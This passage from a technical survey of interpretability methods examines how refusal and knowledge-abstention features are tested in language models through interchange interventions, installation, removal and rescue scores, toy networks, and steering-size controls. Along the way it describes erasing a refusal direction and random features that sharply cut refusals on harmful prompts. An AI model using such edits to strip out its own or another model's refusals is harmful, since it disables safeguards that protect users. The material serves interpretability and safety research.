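Only $Q$ changes during the search, while the weights of the network and the causal model stay fixed. With $P_k$ as the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the edited activation is

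$$h' = Q^\top\big[(I - P_k)\,Q h_b + P_k\,Q h_s\big]$$

If $k = 1$ and $\hat v$ is the first row of $Q$, this simplifies to $h' = h_b + (\hat v^\top h_s - \hat v^\top h_b)\,\hat v$. This is the "setting the projection" edit from the earlier table, with the source's projection as the new value. An interchange intervention on a refusal direction is therefore no harder to run than steering, and it needs no search because the direction is already known.

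In one of their experiments, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The hypothesis was that the network first checks each pair separately. The learned rotation reached an interchange accuracy of up to 100 percent on the swaps used for training, compared with 60 percent for the best grouping of neurons found by brute-force search. Learning the rotation still requires choosing $k$ by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a learnable boundary between the coordinates that belong to a variable and those that don't, which made the method practical for Alpaca, a large language model.

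A high score can still leave it unclear what a subspace represents. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace of a BERT model that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further rotation split it almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. The subspace apparently held only the information needed to compute the relation later, rather than the relation itself. The matching subspaces in the object-pair network did not split in this way. A subspace that seems to represent "harm recognised" might similarly hold facts about the request that later layers use to work out that it is harmful.

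A learned rotation can also pass by exploiting pathways the network doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore call matching under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. A refusal direction fixed before the swaps is less likely to pass by accident.

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Interchange accuracy counts matches with a causal model, but a claim about a single feature calls for a measure of how much of the behaviour the feature accounts for. Che and Li define three such measures. Each uses pairs of matched inputs, which for refusal would be a harmful request $c_1$ and a similar harmless request $c_0$. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's natural values on them, and let $Y(c, z)$ be the amount of refusal on input $c$ when the experimenter sets the feature to $z$. The natural contrast is the average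 difference without any edit:

$$\Delta = \mathbb E\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]$$

Installation gives the harmless request the harmful request's value, and removal does the reverse. Both are fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb E\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta},\qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb E\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta}$$

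A value of 1 means the swap moves refusal all the way to the level of the other condition, and 0 means it has no average effect. The fractions are meaningless if the natural contrast is close to zero, so Che and Li run the tests only when the contrast's confidence interval excludes zero.

Downstream rescue starts from a harmful request and makes two edits. An upstream edit $U$, at an earlier point in the network, disturbs the feature and lowers refusal. With that edit still in place, the experimenter restores the feature to $Z_1$ at its own location and measures how much refusal returns. Writing $Y_U$ for refusal under the upstream edit alone and $Y_{U+R}$ for refusal after the restoration,

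$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb E\big[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\big]}{\mathbb E\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\big]}$$

The denominator is the drop in refusal caused by the upstream edit. It equals the natural contrast when the edit lowers refusal exactly to its level on harmless prompts.

Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation, and use by the larger of removal and rescue. They count rescue as use because it shows an upstream effect on behaviour passing through the feature. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes copying activations into a run that lacks a behaviour, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, from copying them out of such a run, which tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. On that account, installation and rescue would both be tests of sufficiency, because both restore something. Since the classification is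 debatable, it seems best to report removal and rescue separately, as Che and Li do, and not only the larger of them.

The same swaps can measure mediation in the strict sense described earlier. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect of a change in input as the part of its effect that disappears when the mediator keeps its old value. For the change from a harmless request to a harmful one, the indirect effect is the numerator of the removal formula. A direction would completely mediate refusal if the indirect effect equalled the whole contrast, giving a removal score of 1.

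The interpretation of the fractions depends on how the prompts are paired. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a swap can only reveal activations involved in processing the difference between the two prompts. If the harmful requests are about chemistry and the harmless ones are about cooking, installation may transfer information about chemistry as well as harm. The swap cannot reveal anything involved equally in processing both prompts, such as the mechanisms that make the network reply as an assistant.

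A high installation score is easier to get late in the network. An activation in a late layer contains the results of all earlier steps, so copying it can restore a refusal without copying the components that detected the harm. A feature that only represents the coming words "I'm sorry" could score 1 on both installation and removal. That feature would be part of the mechanism, but it would not explain how the network computes whether to refuse.

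### Three toy networks

The formulas need a number for refusal. It can be the share of replies that are refusals, or a graded score. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) gets a graded score from the network's scores $z_t$ for each possible first token of the reply, comparing tokens that open refusals with tokens that open compliant answers:

$$G = \log\!\!\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{refusal}}\!\! e^{z_t} \;-\; \log\!\!\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{compliance}}\!\! e^{z_t}$$

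First tokens worked well for this purpose in the model studied most closely, where all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

The first toy network resembles the one in the previous section, but it has a score to which the formulas apply. It refuses when the score $y$ is above zero, where

$$y = 4h + 5\max(0,\, s - 3) - 2$$

Harmless requests have $h = s = 0$, which gives $y = -2$, and harmful ones have $h = s = 1$, which gives $y = 2$. The natural contrast is therefore 4.

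Steering $s$ to 4 on a harmless request gives $y = 0 + 5 - 2 = 3$, so the network refuses. But installing or removing the natural value of $s$ leaves $y$ unchanged, because the term with $s$ is zero unless $s$ exceeds 3. Installing $h = 1$ on a harmless request raises $y$ from $-2$ to 2, and removing it from a harmful one lowers $y$ from 2 to $-2$. So $h$ scores 1 on both tests and $s$ scores 0 on both.

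The choice of measure can change the fraction of the effect that an experimenter finds. If an experimenter installed half of the natural difference in $h$, the score would rise to 0, covering half of the contrast in $y$. The network would still not refuse, so the refusal rate would show no effect. At $h = 0.6$ the network would refuse, so the refusal rate would show the full effect, while the score would show 60 percent of it.

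Now let two features carry the information about harm, with $h_1 = h_2 = 0$ on harmless requests and $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ on harmful ones, and let either be enough:

$$y = 4\max(h_1, h_2) - 2$$

Installing $h_1$ produces the full effect, but removing it does nothing, because $h_2$ still has its harmful value. Suppose the upstream edit in a rescue test sets both features to 0. The score falls to $-2$, and restoring $h_1$ alone brings it back to 2, so rescue equals 1.

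If the network needs both features, the score is

$$y = 4\min(h_1, h_2) - 2$$

Installing $h_1$ now has no effect, because $h_2$ is still 0. Removing $h_1$ on a harmful request eliminates the refusal, and restoring $h_1$ after the same upstream edit does not bring the refusal back.

| Network | Feature tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4h + 5\max(0, s-3) - 2$ | $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
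| $4h + 5\max(0, s-3) - 2$ | $h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4\max(h_1, h_2) - 2$ (redundant) | $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $4\min(h_1, h_2) - 2$ (jointly needed) | $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two networks are graded versions of the OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain why restoring and removing find different components. They add that real transformers can contain both structures. A later attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and backup heads, which take over when something disrupts the usual ones, behave like an OR gate. Backup is often incomplete, and in one study they cite, it replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution. At that rate, a feature that normally supplied the entire contrast would score only about 0.3 on removal.

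These networks also show that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the whole contrast. In the redundant network, the whole contrast is 4, but the indirect effect through $h_1$ is 0, and so is the direct effect, the part of the contrast that remains after $h_1$ is set to its harmful value. In the network that needs both features, each effect is 4. Reporting only removal would make $h_1$ look irrelevant in the redundant network, and reporting only installation would make it look irrelevant in the other.

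Rescue equals installation in all four rows because the upstream edit I chose sets everything to 0, which turns the harmful request into a harmless one as far as $y$ is concerned. Other upstream edits can give different rescue scores. If the edit sets only $h_1$ to 0 in the network that needs both features, restoring $h_1$ recovers the whole refusal, and rescue scores 1 instead of 0. If the edit sets $h$ to 0 in the first network and also lowers the constant from $-2$ to $-6$, the score falls from 2 to $-6$. Restoring $h$ then raises it only to $-2$, which undoes half of the damage, although $h$ still scores 1 on installation and removal. A low rescue score may therefore mean that the upstream edit did much of its damage through something other than the restored feature.

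### From results to conclusions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends judging a proposed circuit by a pattern of interventions. Restoring the component should bring the behaviour back, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and the effects should carry over to new examples. For a single feature, installation, removal and rescue tests together cover much of this pattern, and a weak result on one doesn't rule out strong results on the others.

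The table below assumes that steering with the feature changes refusal and that the natural contrast is clearly above zero. Real results will usually fall between its rows, so confidence intervals matter. Each conclusion applies only to the kinds of prompt tested, the place and tokens edited, and the method used to write the value into the network. Even if a swapped value is natural by itself, combining it with the network's other activations can create a state that no input would produce.

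| Installation | Removal | Rescue | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Editing the feature controls refusal, but there is no evidence that its natural values matter at this place. |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | The feature's natural value is enough to produce refusal, and refusals depend on it. It could represent recognised harm, the decision, or the wording of the reply. |
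| Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 | The natural value is enough to produce refusal. Other components probably carry the same information, so refusals survive without it. |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Refusals depend on the feature, but it probably needs other components to produce one. |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 | The natural value is enough to produce refusal, but there is no evidence of use. Compensation, or an upstream edit that acts by other routes, may be hiding it. |
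| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | The feature accounts for part of the difference between refusing and complying, and other components account for the rest. |

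## Setting published features to values that occur naturally

Che and Li ran installation, removal and downstream rescue on features that other researchers had published. Their October 2026 audit is mainly about what they call knowledge abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer. Refusal is only a positive control, which checks whether the tests can detect an effect. In that control, the model refuses because the prompt tells it to, not because the request is harmful. The results for abstention may not carry over to safety refusals, since Joad and colleagues found that directions for refusals based on missing capabilities cluster separately from those for safety refusals. But Che and Li compare steering with natural values on the same features, which papers on the refusal direction have rarely done.

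### The entity features

The main features come from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They measured how much more often each SAE feature was active at the last token of names in one group than in the other, then picked the features that separated the groups best across all four types of entity. The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", and the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan".

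They then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature's decoder direction, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream vector, made the model decline almost every question. Changing the weights so that no component could write along that direction made it decline far less often. Ferrando and colleagues took this to suggest that the direction plays "a crucial role in the model's knowledge refusal behavior". Their argument has the same form as the one for the refusal direction.

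Che and Li first checked that the original findings could be replicated. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with a score of 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the published steering raised abstention from 33.0 to 79.0 percent, with a similar rise for every type of entity.

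Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by looking for stock phrases, a rule that would have given a steered abstention rate of 92.3 percent. Che and Li instead had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, sort the responses into six categories. A response counted as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. Two people also labelled 574 responses without knowing which edit had produced them. Against their labels, the language model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other responses) was 0.94. This may be slightly too high, because Che and Li also used those 574 responses to develop the categories. If the remaining errors are equally common with and without an edit, they should matter little for the installation and removal fractions, because they shrink the effect and the natural contrast by the same factor.

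### Natural and extreme values

In the dose test, Che and Li used 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the unknown-entity feature to a fixed value only at the last token of the entity's name. Without this edit, the feature's median value on these questions was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7.

| Value of the feature | Abstention | Change, with 95% interval where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | |
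| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of unedited values | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value the published steering reaches | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The results of the two edits differed by 10.5 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 14.6. Both edits used the same feature, token and method, so this is good evidence that the magnitude of the value matters. But Che and Li tested no value between 15.5 and 117.8, so the effect could begin near the top of the natural range.

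Setting the feature to the high value raised the abstention rate by only 12 points, while the published steering raised it by 46. Both give the feature about the same value at the entity's last token, but the published steering also edits all the later tokens of the prompt. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but their unedited abstention rates differed by only 4 points, which is too little to explain the gap. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on editing the later tokens, although Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature for its values at the entity's name.

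The alias test makes a natural change to the prompt by replacing a rare name for an entity with a common one. For example, "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" is easier for the model than "What genre is *BFP4F*?" Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Common names also raise the value of the known-entity feature. Che and Li then copied activations from the common-name prompt into the model's run on the rare-name prompt. Copying the full residual stream vector at the entity token raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6).

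This rules out the explanation that Che and Li edited the wrong place, because nearly all of the advantage passes through that token at that layer. But the full vector also contains the identity of the game, which the model probably needs to name its genre. A feature that only represented "I recognise this" might not improve accuracy even if the model used it to decide whether to answer. The alias test is therefore weaker evidence about abstention than the dose test.

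### Swaps between matched questions

For the main tests, Che and Li paired each question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown entity. They tried to install abstention by setting the feature on the known question to its value on the unknown one, and to remove abstention by doing the reverse.

Che and Li tested the two published features on 148 pairs in Gemma. To find out whether any failure was specific to SAE features, they also used difference-in-means to fit a known–unknown direction in Gemma 2 2B and another in Llama 3.1 8B. For an example of high scores, they turned to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Some of the features identified in that paper detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form.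 Che and Li treated 147 of these features as one set and tested it on nouns that had not been used to find them.

| Representation | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
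| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 44.75 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, decoder rule | 7.32 logits | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement features, encoder rule | 7.32 logits | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The contrast for the agreement features is measured in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The two rules are different ways of writing the same values into the model.

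Installing the unknown-entity feature raised abstention by 3.4 points and removing it lowered abstention by 2.0, out of a natural contrast of 27.7. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 1.4 and 5.4. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero. But with only 148 pairs the intervals are wide, reaching 0.34 of the contrast for installing the unknown-entity feature and 0.39 for removing the known-entity feature. The results are good evidence that neither feature accounts for most of the contrast at this place, but either could still account for a third of it.

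Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They found a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but pushes the output away from refusal. Removing it hardly changed the model's prediction for the invented country "Norlandia".

The agreement features score far higher, which shows that the tests can return values close to 1, but these features are not a fair benchmark for the entity features. Che and Li set 147 features at six places. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so the last of those places is the final residual stream, from which the model directly computes the next word. High installation scores are easier to get that late in a network. The rescue score of 0.88 also covers only a small part of the behaviour, because the upstream edit had removed 1.2 of the 7.3 logits.

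### Opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma

Installation of the known–unknown direction had a larger effect in Llama, while removal had a larger effect in Gemma. In Llama, installation raised abstention on questions about known entities from 30.0 to 70.0 percent, but removal lowered abstention on questions about unknown entities only from 74.8 to 71.8 percent. In Gemma, installation raised abstention on known entities only from 30.4 to 37.8 percent, while removal lowered abstention on unknown entities from 58.1 to 41.2 percent.

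Gemma's scores look like weaker versions of those from the toy network that needs two features together. Llama's installation and removal scores look like those from the redundant network, but its rescue score is much lower. The upstream edit lowered Llama's abstention rate from 74.8 to 62.3 percent, and restoring the direction raised it only to 65.5 percent. That is a rescue score of 0.26 (interval 0.12 to 0.40), compared with 1 in the redundant network, so pure redundancy doesn't fit Llama's results.

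One possible reason is that the upstream edit changes the entity token at layer 12, but the restoration comes at layer 15. In between, attention can copy the altered information to later tokens, where restoring the entity token no longer helps. The upstream edit may also have mostly affected unusual questions. It reduced abstentions by only 50 out of 400, and on those questions the direction may never have been strong enough to cause abstention by itself.

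The two models may also differ less than they appear to, because abstention is a yes-or-no measure. Suppose two features each add 1 to a score, and a model abstains when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, either feature is enough, but if it is 1.5, both are necessary. Llama and Gemma could therefore combine the same kind of information in the same way and differ only in their thresholds.

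Llama's 0.89 is the strongest result for any of the entity representations, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that a plain difference of class averages in a Qwen3 model also captured information about topic and how current a question was. Che and Li's swaps match questions by type, which should remove some of this information, but the paired entities still differ in ways other than familiarity.

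### Compensation by later components

A low removal score can also come from the backup behaviour described earlier, known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how the later layers' contributions to the model's top answer changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, those changes made up for most of the drop in the answer's logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the top answer, suppressing it less.

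*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same phenomenon when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes overcompensated for the ablation. Llama's removal score of 0.07 may therefore understate how much the model depends on the direction, as Che and Li acknowledge, but no standard correction factor exists.

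It is less clear that compensation explains why removal had so much less effect than installation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't react to damage at all. They studied four models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Many later components already pushed against those neurons before any edit, and their push varied almost linearly with the strength of the neurons' signal, as long as that signal stayed in its natural range. When an experimenter removes the signal, this opposition fades, and the change looks like repair.

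Linear opposition of this kind would weaken the effect of installing a value as much as the effect of removing one. On a graded score it would lower both fractions equally, so it can't by itself explain the gap between 0.89 and 0.07. That gap would require a threshold like the one above, or components that act only when the signal is missing. But Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task with one-word answers, and abstention in Llama may work differently.

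One reason the entity feature needs an extreme value to raise abstention may be that the next layer partly reverses the edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, layers partly reverse what the layer just before them wrote. The reversal grew when they doubled the earlier layer's contribution, and they suggest that steering may have to overpower it. The reversal is a poor defence of the claim that the model uses the feature, because the next layer should also partly reverse the feature's natural value on an unedited question. The defence works only if the reversal depends on the rest of the residual stream, so that the next layer keeps the value in a question about an unknown entity and reverses it in one about a known entity. Patrawala and colleagues think that layers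 do filter features by context, but they did not test this directly.

### How the value gets into the model

The vector with which an SAE's encoder measures a feature need not point the same way as the feature's decoder direction. For the unknown-entity feature, adding one unit of the decoder direction $d$ raises the measured value by only about 0.28. The simple clamping formula from the earlier table would therefore achieve little more than a quarter of the requested change. Che and Li correct for this by making the edit about 3.5 times longer. If $s(h)$ is the encoder's current reading and $z^*$ the value they want,

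$$h' = h + \frac{z^* - s(h)}{0.28}\,d$$

The achieved values then matched the requests closely, with a median of 15.45 in the dose test for a request of 15.54.

The feature's value differs by 4.6 on average between unknown and known entities, so a typical installation adds about 16 units of the decoder direction $d$, whereas the published steering adds 400 units at every token it edits. In the SAE's own reconstruction of the activation, a difference of 4.6 in the feature's value accounts for only 4.6 units of $d$. Che and Li's installation is 3.5 times that size, and they still found little effect.

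There is more than one reasonable way to set several features at once. The decoder rule adds each feature's decoder direction in proportion to the requested change. The encoder rule searches for an edit that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values. Che and Li tried both rules on the agreement features, using the same nouns and requested values.

The encoder rule set the features far more accurately than the decoder rule but reproduced the behaviour less well. In the installation test, its largest average error for any noun pair was less than a millionth, compared with 0.21 for the decoder rule. Both rules recovered the right verb on almost all of the 232 pairs, but the average error in the model's preference for that verb was 1.48 logits with the encoder rule and 0.60 with the decoder rule. Installation was 0.95 with the decoder rule and 0.80 with the encoder rule, and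 rescue was 0.88 and 0.56 respectively, while removal hardly differed.

Later layers take the residual stream as input, rather than the encoder's readings, and many different edits to the stream produce the same readings. The encoder rule finds one of these edits, which need not resemble the change that a natural input would cause. Someone who ran only the encoder rule would have concluded that the features transmit little more than half of the upstream effect. The low scores of the published entity features likewise apply only to the edit that Che and Li used, and another edit that sets the same values might score higher.

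Using directions avoids most of this problem, because an experimenter can set an activation's projection onto a direction exactly without changing anything orthogonal to that direction. When Che and Li instead wrote the known–unknown directions through SAE decoders, about three quarters of the edit's length was orthogonal to the direction.

### The refusal direction as a positive control

For the control, Che and Li computed a direction with the difference-in-means method of Arditi and colleagues, but replaced the harmful and harmless instructions with pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or refuse. They tested the direction in Gemma 2 2B on 100 held-out prompts.

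| Edit | Where | Change in refusal, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Projection set to the average for refusal prompts | Layer 15, last prompt token | +29 points (18 to 39) |
| Projection set to the average for answer prompts | Layer 15, last prompt token | −6 points (−11 to −2) |
| Projection set to zero | Layer 15, last prompt token | −5 points (−10 to −1) |
| Direction erased | All layers and tokens | −45 points (−55 to −35) |

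The rise of 29 points matters most for the question of mechanism because it came from an ordinary value of the direction at a single token, so an extreme edit can't explain it. It also makes the small effects of the entity features more believable, since the same model responded to a natural value of this direction at about the same depth. The comparison isn't perfect, because the last prompt token is where the model starts its reply, and a value there has a shorter route to the output than one at the entity's name.

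Che and Li don't report the natural contrast for refusal, or any installation, removal or rescue fractions, in the main text or the appendices. It is therefore unclear what share of the natural contrast the 29 points represent. If the instruction to refuse normally changed the refusal rate by 40 points, the installation fraction would be about 0.7, and if it changed the rate by 100 points, the fraction would be 0.29. Removal accounts for about a fifth as much of the contrast as installation does, whatever the contrast is. The human check of the labels doesn't cover these numbers, because a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored refusal.

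The control gives some support to Arditi and colleagues' claim that their direction is sufficient for refusal, since a natural value at one token caused many refusals. The support is only indirect because Che and Li used a newer Gemma model and a direction that may represent "the prompt says to refuse" and have little to do with harm.

Erasing the direction everywhere had a large effect, as it did for Arditi and colleagues, but removing it at one token had a small one, so whether the direction also looks necessary depends on how much of the network the experimenter edits. At that token, setting the projection to zero had almost the same effect as setting it to a natural value, so the choice of zero probably doesn't explain the large effect of erasing the direction everywhere. Many tokens and layers may carry the same information, so that the model depends on the direction but not at any single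 place. Alternatively, erasing the direction everywhere may disrupt other computations that use it. The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues leaves the same two possibilities open for the unknown-entity feature. An experimenter could help separate them by setting the projection at every layer and token to its value in the matching answer prompt, which would remove the instruction's natural effect on the direction without forcing the projection to zero.

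## The size of the edit and random-direction controls

Che and Li tested both a feature's natural value and a large edit, so they could separate the effects of the two. Few papers on refusal steering do this, so readers usually have to judge from the reported strength and the control experiments whether an edit worked because of its direction or its size.

### What a large edit does to the model

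Before an attention or feed-forward part reads the residual stream, the transformer rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector that is $\eta$ times as long as the activation and at a right angle to it. The sum is longer than the activation by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so after rescaling, everything the activation originally contained shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}$$

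of its usual size. That is 99.5 percent for $\eta = 0.1$, 71 percent for $\eta = 1$ and 45 percent for $\eta = 2$. The published steering of the unknown-entity feature used a vector about twice as long as the activation. If the two were roughly at a right angle, the next layer received the information about the question at less than half strength, and any other vector of that length would have had the same effect.

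A random vector is nearly always close to perpendicular to any fixed direction. The cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. A random edit therefore adds very little to the projection on the refusal direction, but it makes that projection, like every other part of the original activation, a smaller share of the edited activation.

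Steering also puts the model into states that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this happens with probability one for both random and difference-in-means vectors. Intuitively, prompts are countable, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space. To match another prompt's activation, a steering vector would have to lead exactly from one of these points to another. The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero, and the paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which it isn't zero.

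They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small chat models, using an algorithm that tests every possible token at each position. It recovered the prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match for the first token. When they accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths.

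The theorem applies equally to a vector a thousandth as long as the activation, so it doesn't show that large edits are worse than small ones. Much the same reasoning applies to an interchange intervention on one feature. In practice, the important question is how far the edited state is from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

### How to report the size

A steering coefficient by itself says little, because the residual stream has a different scale in each model and at each layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of unedited activations at the same layer:

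$$\eta = \frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

This ratio measures how much the edit disturbs the activation as a whole. It doesn't reveal whether the direction's new value is natural, which requires a second number, such as

$$\kappa = \frac{p' - \bar p_{\text{harmless}}}{\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $p'$ is the projection after the edit. A typical harmless request has $\kappa = 0$ and a typical harmful one has $\kappa = 1$.

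An edit can be small by one measure and large by the other. In the invented example from earlier, the projection is about 4 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones. If activations have a length of 100, adding 20 gives a modest $\eta = 0.2$ but $\kappa = 3.3$, which is far outside the natural range. For a direction that separates the two groups by 50, an edit with $\eta = 0.5$ gives only $\kappa = 1$. Percentiles of the unedited values are also useful, since averages don't show how much individual requests vary.

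Some papers already use natural units. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measure the strength of added directions in multiples of the average difference between two kinds of prompt. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered persona features at twice each feature's highest value in their data. They chose such strong edits to make the effects easy to judge, and the unit makes it obvious that the edits are outside the natural range.

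Papers should also report how many tokens and layers they edit, since most of the effect of steering the unknown-entity feature seems to depend on editing the later tokens.

### What each control rules out

A control edit should match the tested edit in everything except what the direction represents. No single control does this, so different controls rule out different explanations.

| Control | What it has in common with the tested edit | Explanation it can rule out |
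|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length, layers and tokens | Any edit of this length changes refusal. |
| Random SAE feature | Length, and being a learned feature | Any feature at this strength changes refusal. |
| Covariance-matched direction | Length, and lying where activations normally vary | Any edit along the model's usual lines of variation changes refusal. |
| Shuffled-label direction | Length, prompts and method of construction | Any difference between two averages of these activations changes refusal. |
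| KL-matched direction | Amount of change in the model's output on unrelated text | Any equally disruptive edit changes refusal. |

The first control is easy to run but rather weak. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a uniformly random direction lies mostly along those in which they hardly vary. Later layers may be less sensitive to changes along these directions, so a random edit could have less effect than the tested one even if the tested direction has nothing to do with refusal. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes two better baselines. One is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and the other is the difference between two real activations. For a refusal experiment, either would need rescaling to the length of the tested edit.

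To get a shuffled-label direction, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and computes the difference in means again. The result is close to a covariance-matched direction, since it is a difference between averages of randomly chosen real activations. With small prompt sets, it may also retain some of the true direction by chance.

The experimenter needs many control directions as well as many prompts. If none of $n$ random directions has an effect, up to $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ of all random directions could still have it, at 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is 95 percent for one direction and 63 percent for three, and it takes 59 directions to bring it below 5 percent. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tested its refusal direction under seven sets of instructions but ran the random and shuffled-label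 controls under only two, with one random seed. It therefore limits its claim of specificity to those conditions and control directions.

Edits of equal size can do very different amounts of damage to a model's output. In an experiment on a Gemma model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that amplifying several features together made 58.3 percent of outputs degenerate, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions of matched size. A random direction may therefore leave refusal unchanged only because it does less damage than the tested edit.

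The KL-matched control addresses this by making the two edits about equally disruptive on unrelated text. It matches their KL divergence on that text, which measures how much each edit changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Raj compared learned directions with norm-matched, shuffled-label and KL-matched ones in four models and seven behaviours, including refusal. Overall, the learned directions had substantially larger effects than all three controls. But Raj's main score compares the model's probabilities for two prewritten answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model would still write coherent text.

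A dose curve, which shows refusal at many steering strengths, can reveal differences that a test at one strength would miss. The eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues were nearly interchangeable only at high strength. At moderate strengths, the directions for safety and content policy raised refusal steeply, while those for missing capabilities and underspecified requests raised it more gradually. The similarity at high strength is therefore partly due to the effect leveling off. A dose curve is most useful when it marks the natural range, because an effect that appears only beyond that range is probably due to the size of the edit.

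The last check is whether the model still writes coherent text and actually refuses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steering could make every reply from a Qwen3 model begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without editing its activations, gave the same proportion. In Gemma, 30 to 40 percent of replies became full refusals when the added vector was shorter than the activation, and 87 percent did when it was longer.

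### Random edits remove refusals more easily than they create them

Two SAE studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what random features do. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering Qwen3-4B with a random feature lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts in a mixed dataset from 76.0 to 1.2 percent. Khindkar and Povarova set 250 features of Gemma 2 9B to their average values on harmful prompts, which made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. Using average values from questions about the model itself made it refuse 7 of 50. Random features of matched magnitude caused no refusals in 150 trials.

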